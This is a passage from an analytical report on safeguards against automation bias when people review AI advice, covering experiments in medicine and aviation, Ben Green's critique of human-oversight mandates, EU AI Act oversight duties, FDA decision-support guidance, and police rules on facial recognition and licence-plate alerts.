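*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of forcing people to think before accepting an AI's suggestion. The study recruited 199 people online to replace ingredients in meals with lower-carbohydrate ones, using suggestions from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away, but participants gave the worst ratings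 to the designs that reduced it most. People who enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the help least, got most of the benefit.

A gentler approach is to make the advice less definite, so that the doctor still has to choose. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues tested this on 228 American critical care physicians in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026). Each physician decided how much fluid and blood-pressure medication to give in up to six difficult cases. Five experts had rated every possible choice beforehand. The AI did well on sepsis patients in general but poorly on these cases.

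| What the AI displayed | Decisions that were optimal | If physicians had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

People made the best decisions when given a single recommendation, the most direct form of advice. They did clearly better with it than with a list of options to avoid, but no format differed significantly from working unaided.

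With a single recommendation, physicians chose the AI's treatment in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% without advice. This increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice, which looks like over-reliance. However, when the advice was poor, the share choosing a treatment one step away from it, such as a little more fluid, also rose from 25.5% to 38.8%, though this could be chance. These nearby choices were optimal far more often than choices further off. When the advice was good, the share choosing a neighbouring treatment fell from 48.7% to 21.3%, which is unlikely to be chance.

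Physicians did not distinguish good advice from bad in the same way when it came as a list. Those who saw options to consider moved towards them whether they were good or bad. When the list of treatments to avoid wrongly included a good one, the share choosing a listed treatment dropped from 15.5% to 4.1%. Sivaraman and colleagues suspect that deciphering several options took attention away from the patient. Their evidence is a handful of written comments, including one from a physician frustrated by "opposing recommendations with similar confidence". Even so, the results give reason to doubt that vaguer advice makes people think harder about the case.

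### Practice with failures

Telling people that a system can fail does not seem to help much. The students who prescribed drugs in Lyell's experiment had read that the alerts were sometimes wrong, and most still missed the errors that the system did not flag. People may find it more persuasive to see a failure themselves.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested exposure to a program's errors during training in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008). Their 24 participants ran a simulated industrial process with help from a program that diagnosed faults. Some saw wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that the program could make them. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses later checked the program's diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. Participants who later followed a wrong diagnosis tended to be those who had checked least.

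This is a small, old laboratory study of a rather narrow skill. In medicine, checking is not enough, because a doctor can open the right page and still misread it, as many of Lyell's students did. Training that focuses too much on failures could also discourage people from taking good advice, as ill-fitting responses did in the Kenyan clinics.

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then worked with a chatbot in a purpose-built web exercise. To find out whether any effect of this practice lasts, researchers would have to test the students again on wrong advice months later and compare them with students who had only the lecture.

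### Making people answer for their decisions

People may check more if they expect to have to explain themselves. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, had students perform a flight task and told some they would have to justify their performance. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors.

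Staff who must account for a patient's outcome have a reason to check the computer, but those who must account for speed or for matching a forecast have a reason not to. Where staff must give reasons for overriding the software, as in Taiwanese triage, it would be fairer to sometimes require reasons for agreeing with it too.

Professionals may respond less than students to being held accountable. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also told some of their airline pilots that they would have to account for their performance. This made no significant difference, perhaps because pilots already felt accountable and had little room to feel more so. Pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. That is only a correlation, and the study does not show how an airline or a hospital could create this feeling in people who lack it.

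People can also write a justification without having looked at anything. Requiring a specific check avoids this. Roseville's officers, for example, must read a plate aloud to the dispatcher before a stop.

### Planted errors

An organization can plant mistakes to find out whether reviewers are checking. Airports have long done this with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage, then notifies the screener that the weapon was fake.

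Planting known errors lets a hospital measure how many AI mistakes a radiologist catches. Suppose a radiologist reviews 500 AI findings a month and ten are wrong. Nobody knows which ten, so nobody can say how many the radiologist caught. If the hospital plants 20 known errors and the radiologist catches 15, the catch rate is probably between 51% and 91%. That range is wide after one month, but it narrows as results build up. Planting errors also keeps mistakes common enough that people have a reason to keep looking for them.

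Axon's Draft One, which drafts police reports from body camera audio, has offered departments an option that inserts obvious errors for the officer to remove before submitting the report. This tests whether the officer has read the draft, but not whether the officer has compared it with what happened. In 2024 the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which had decided not to accept reports written with AI, described one that was otherwise excellent but mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. An officer skimming for obvious errors could easily miss that, so a useful planted error would have to be just as plausible.

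A plausible planted error is dangerous if it gets into a patient's record or a criminal case. The software would have to reveal every planted error before anyone could act on it, and keep a log as proof. Reviewers may also learn to recognize the fakes, or resent being tested. The argument for using planted errors in hospitals and police stations relies more on reasoning and their use at airports than on trials.

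| Safeguard | Main evidence | With correct advice | With wrong advice | Cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | Jabbour and colleagues | Accuracy up 4.4 points, against 2.9 without them | Accuracy down 9.1 points, against 11.3 without them; could be chance | Clinicians need to know how to read them |
| Written explanations | Xu and colleagues | Lay people's accuracy up about 13% | Lay people's accuracy down about 21%; physicians steady | Unearned confidence |
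| Citations | Chanda and colleagues | 77% switched if a passage seemed supportive, 34% if not | 35% held firm if a passage seemed supportive, 92% if not; not randomized | Reading time; errors that look well sourced |
| Coloured confidence ratings | Qazi and colleagues | Score up 7.6 points, with no separate figure | Score up 7.6 points, with no separate figure | Extra models to run; false reassurance from a wrong rating |
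| Answering first | Everett and colleagues; Xu and colleagues | Possibly a slightly lower score | Less deference | About a minute a case |
| Several options instead of one | Sivaraman and colleagues | No clear benefit | No better at spotting poor advice | More to read and compare |
| Practice with failures | Bahner, Hüper and Manzey | Not known | More checking, but not complete | Training time; possible loss of trust |
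| Accountability for accuracy | Skitka, Mosier and Burdick | Not known | Fewer errors by students; no clear effect on pilots | Time spent on justifications |
| Planted errors | Airport screening | Not known | Measures how many errors reviewers catch | A planted error could escape |

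## Legal duties to have a human check

Hospitals and police forces can choose whether to adopt the safeguards researchers have tried, but a law can make a human check compulsory. If the law requires only that a person review the computer's output, an officer can comply by glancing at a facial recognition match and agreeing with it. Whether a compulsory check catches errors depends largely on whether it uses evidence from outside the system, happens before anyone acts, and is recorded, and on what happens to people who skip it.

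### Green's argument against relying on human review

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that a requirement for human review can do harm. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 documents from around the world, mostly laws and bills. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a computer, 14 stress that officials keep their own discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. His argument runs as follows:

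1. Governments allow algorithms in high-stakes decisions on the condition that a person oversees each decision.
2. People cannot reliably do this.
3. The condition therefore gives false assurance, and agencies adopt faulty systems that they would otherwise have to fix or reject.
4. It also moves responsibility from the leaders who chose the system to the official who used it.
5. Governments should therefore stop treating human oversight as a sufficient reason to allow an algorithm.

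Green argues that people cannot oversee algorithms reliably by examining each type of rule in turn. A ban on "solely" automated decisions is easy to get around, because any token human involvement satisfies it. Officials with real discretion often use it badly. Police in London judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were, and judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants. None of the documents that call for "meaningful" involvement defines it, but they suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree with the system, understand it and weigh all the evidence. Green replies that most officials can already disagree, that explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and that automation bias persists after training.

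Green's main example of false assurance is a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court. It let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion in sentencing. The court upheld the sentence in the case because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it is not allowed to change any sentence, and that if it is allowed to, the judge's discretion does not remove the court's worries about errors and bias.

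He cites Detroit's police chief, who blamed Robert Williams's arrest on sloppy detective work. The chief had admitted that the department's facial recognition system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green also argues that even perfect review would not justify some systems. If a surveillance tool violates people's rights when it works correctly, catching its errors does not stop the violation and makes the tool harder to oppose.

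### Putting the burden of proof on the institution

Green would keep people in these decisions, but he wants an agency to write a report justifying an algorithm before using it. The report would answer two questions.

The first question is whether to use an algorithm in the decision at all. Some uses should be banned, and Green includes police facial recognition among them. For other uses, this depends on how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much human discretion the decision needs. A trustworthy algorithm can make routine predictions with little human involvement, but an untrustworthy one should not be used in a decision that needs a lot of discretion. In cases between these, people should decide without the algorithm unless research shows that it helps them.

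The second question is whether people can oversee the system. The agency would run experiments, first with lay people and then with the staff who will use the system, and would adopt it only if they made better decisions with it. It would also need a plan to monitor them afterwards. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve new surveillance technology.

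The best objection to this argument is that people oversee some systems quite well. Green acknowledges that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode many wrong scores, and Roseville's police avoided stopping anyone over a misread plate. The hotline staff had the call and the family's records, and the officers could see the plate itself. A reviewer who has only the system's output, or the same picture the software used, is much less able to catch errors. This suggests that lawmakers could improve review by specifying the evidence it must use. The objection does not undermine Green's demand for proof, since he wants agencies to produce results like Roseville's.

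The evidence about judges is also open to dispute. Green says risk scores leave out factors judges must consider, so a judge who detains someone despite a recommendation to release may be weighing one of those factors. More detention may be bad policy, but it does not show that each override was a mistake.

Delaying a useful tool also causes harm. Officials make errors without algorithms, and nobody requires them to prove in advance that their unaided judgement is good enough. If a tool would prevent 50 wrong decisions a year, a two-year approval process would let 100 of them happen. Green answers that an agency which rejects an algorithm can still pursue other reforms. That is true, but it doesn't help the people affected while a useful tool is under review. A limited randomized trial might be a reasonable compromise, because it can show whether a tool helps before anyone relies on it. Copenhagen's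 emergency service tested its cardiac arrest alerts this way and found no clear benefit.

Finally, staff may behave differently in an experiment than with a full caseload, and a council can approve an inaccurate system because it is popular. Monitoring after adoption is therefore at least as important as the test beforehand.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems most strictly, including many used in policing and medicine. The current text of *Article 14*, published by the European Commission, requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the system, which the article calls automation bias.

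Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organizations that use the systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority is useful because a reviewer who knows the advice is wrong is no safeguard without the power to reject it.

The awareness requirement is the weakest part of the rule, since knowing that the alerts could be wrong did not protect most of the students in Lyell's prescribing experiment. Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective, which could mean much more than awareness if regulators insisted on evidence. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that traditional compliance testing cannot easily handle such a requirement. An inspector can confirm that a reviewer had training and an override button, but must test the reviewer on cases with known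 answers to find out whether they catch errors.

Article 14 is more specific about remote biometric identification (recognizing people from a distance, for example by their faces). Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. A recital to the Act, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that a wrong match can have significant consequences for the person concerned.

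A second reviewer helps less if both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the software produces 100 false matches and one reviewer wrongly confirms 30 of them. If a second reviewer has the same error rate but errs independently, about nine false matches get past both. But people often misjudge the same faces. If the second reviewer accepts 80% of the false matches that the first confirmed, 24 get through. Both reviewers may see the same two pictures, and the rule does not require either to find out where the suspect was at the time.

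The two-person rule also does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. These are the fields in which a false match is most likely to deprive someone of their liberty.

Article 26 still gives suspects some protection. Police may not base a decision with an adverse legal effect "solely" on the output of a system that identifies people after the event. This ban has the weakness that Green found in other bans on "solely" automated decisions, since a line-up of lookalikes would arguably satisfy it. The rules on records are stronger. Police must document each use in the case file and report their use of such systems every year, and organizations must keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months.

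None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national supervision were delayed. According to National Law Review, the earlier of the two new dates applies to uses that include law enforcement, and the later one applies to products that include medical devices.

| High-risk system | When the oversight rules apply |
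|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, including those for law enforcement | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
| AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market or in use by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| The same, if intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, even without such a change |

A police force that starts using a facial recognition system in November 2027 could therefore wait until August 2030 to comply, as long as it does not change the system's design much. The amendments also relaxed a general training duty. Organizations that use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

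### When the FDA expects a clinician to check

In the United States, a clinician's ability to review a recommendation helps to determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software at all. Congress decided in 2016 that some decision support is not a medical device. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the agency's current guidance, lists four conditions that the software must meet:

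- It does not analyze medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
- It works with medical information such as symptoms, test results and treatment guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision or makes recommendations about it.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

Software that analyzes mammograms fails the first condition, so it is a device even if a radiologist can easily check its results. The condition about independent review matters most for software that works from written records, as many language models do.

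In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a presentation from March, the FDA says that suppliers should state the software's purpose and the information it needs, describe in plain language how they developed and tested it, and show relevant facts about the patient, including what is unknown. The FDA also says that automation bias leads to errors of both commission and omission, and that it increases in urgent situations because people have too little time to consider other information. Software for time-critical decisions can therefore fail the independent review condition, however good its explanations are.

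The FDA illustrates the difference with pairs of similar programs:

| FDA does not intend to enforce the rules for devices | FDA keeps the software under its oversight |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future heart problems | Predicts the risk in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends care for chronic low back pain | Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay, to guide immediate action |

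An alarm for stroke or sepsis also counts as a device. The guidance sets no time limit below which a decision counts as urgent. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, notes that the 2022 version did not set one either. The new version moves urgency from the condition about recommendations to the condition about independent review, but Covington says the FDA's overall approach to urgent decisions has not changed.

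The FDA's claim about urgency is plausible, but Rosbach's countdown experiment supports it only in part. The stronger reason to treat urgent software differently is that a doctor with two minutes cannot read much about how the software produced a recommendation.

The FDA has also relaxed its position on software that gives a single answer. Suppliers used to be safer offering a list of options. Now, the FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. In Sivaraman's sepsis experiment, a list of options did not help physicians resist poor advice, so the experiment gives little reason to object to the change.

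A larger problem is that this law requires the software only to make a review possible, and does not require any clinician to carry one out. Software that meets this requirement gets less scrutiny from the FDA. Green criticizes a similar arrangement, in which the prospect of human review becomes a reason to examine the software less. The guidance limits the danger by withholding the exemption where a clinician is unlikely to have time for a review. But the physicians in Qazi's first trial were free to review and reject the recommendations, and the planted errors still lowered their scores.

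A doctor can also read the software's reasons without verifying them. If a program recommends an antibiotic because of a recent hospital stay, the doctor can learn that reason from the program but can confirm the stay only with the patient or the records.

### Police rules that name the evidence

Detroit's 2024 settlement with Robert Williams bars warrants based only on a facial recognition match and a line-up. It also bars officers from holding a line-up based on a match alone. They must first have independent and reliable evidence that connects the person to the crime. The city agreed to train officers in the technology's risks and to audit past cases in which police used it to obtain a warrant.

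The rule about line-ups is the most important part. If detectives must first find phone records, a purchase or some other link, they may clear an innocent person before a witness sees the photo. In Williams's case, that search might have revealed his alibi.

The Federation of American Scientists gives a further reason to require other evidence. Facial recognition is often more accurate than people are, and it tends to fail on difficult images, so a person comparing the same faces may be unable to correct its mistakes. The federation recommends detailed protocols for how police use the results. The Detroit settlement is such a protocol, but it binds only one police department. Other departments have changed their rules only after making a mistake themselves. Police in West Fargo, North Dakota, for example, changed their AI policies after the wrongful arrest of Angela Lipps, Vagle notes.

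Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right* lists six US states that legally require police to verify a licence plate alert before a traffic stop: Kentucky, Montana, New Hampshire, Oregon, Virginia and Washington. The list comes from the Policing Project at New York University. California has no such law.

If the law required officers to compare the plate with the alert, they would catch a misread plate, such as the one on Brandon Upchurch's truck in Toledo. They would catch an outdated listing, like those the Los Angeles audit found, only if the law also required them to call the agency that listed the car, as Roseville's rule does.

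The gunpoint stops in Toledo, York County and Sherwood all happened in states that are not on the list. This is consistent with the laws working, but three well-publicized cases are far too few to show that they do, especially since most Americans live in states without such a law.

### How the rules compare

| Rule | Independent evidence | Before action | Record | If people skip the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
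| EU two-person check | Not required; both people can compare the same images | Yes | Automatic logs; police also document each use | Penalties that each country sets |
| FDA's independent review condition | Available to the clinician, who need not use it | Possible, but not required | None required of the clinician | No penalty under this condition |
| Detroit settlement | Required in addition to the match and the line-up | Yes, before a line-up or a warrant | Audit of past cases | Williams's lawyers can go to court |
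| State plate laws | The plate itself, which cannot reveal an outdated listing | Yes, before the stop | Depends on the state | Depends on the state |

The Detroit settlement and the plate laws handle evidence best because they direct the officer to check something the software did not produce. They can be specific because each deals with one kind of decision. Article 14 covers uses from border control to medical devices, so its general duties could hardly name the evidence to check for each one. Regulators or technical standards could still name it for particular uses.

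Data on compliance are scarce. There are none for the EU rules, which do not apply yet. Written rules have often made little difference among American police, as The Washington Post found when it compared departments' facial recognition arrests with their own policies.

Roseville's better result may be partly due to the dispatcher, who notices before the stop if an officer has skipped the check. In Toledo, the reprimand for skipping the check came only after Upchurch was harmed.
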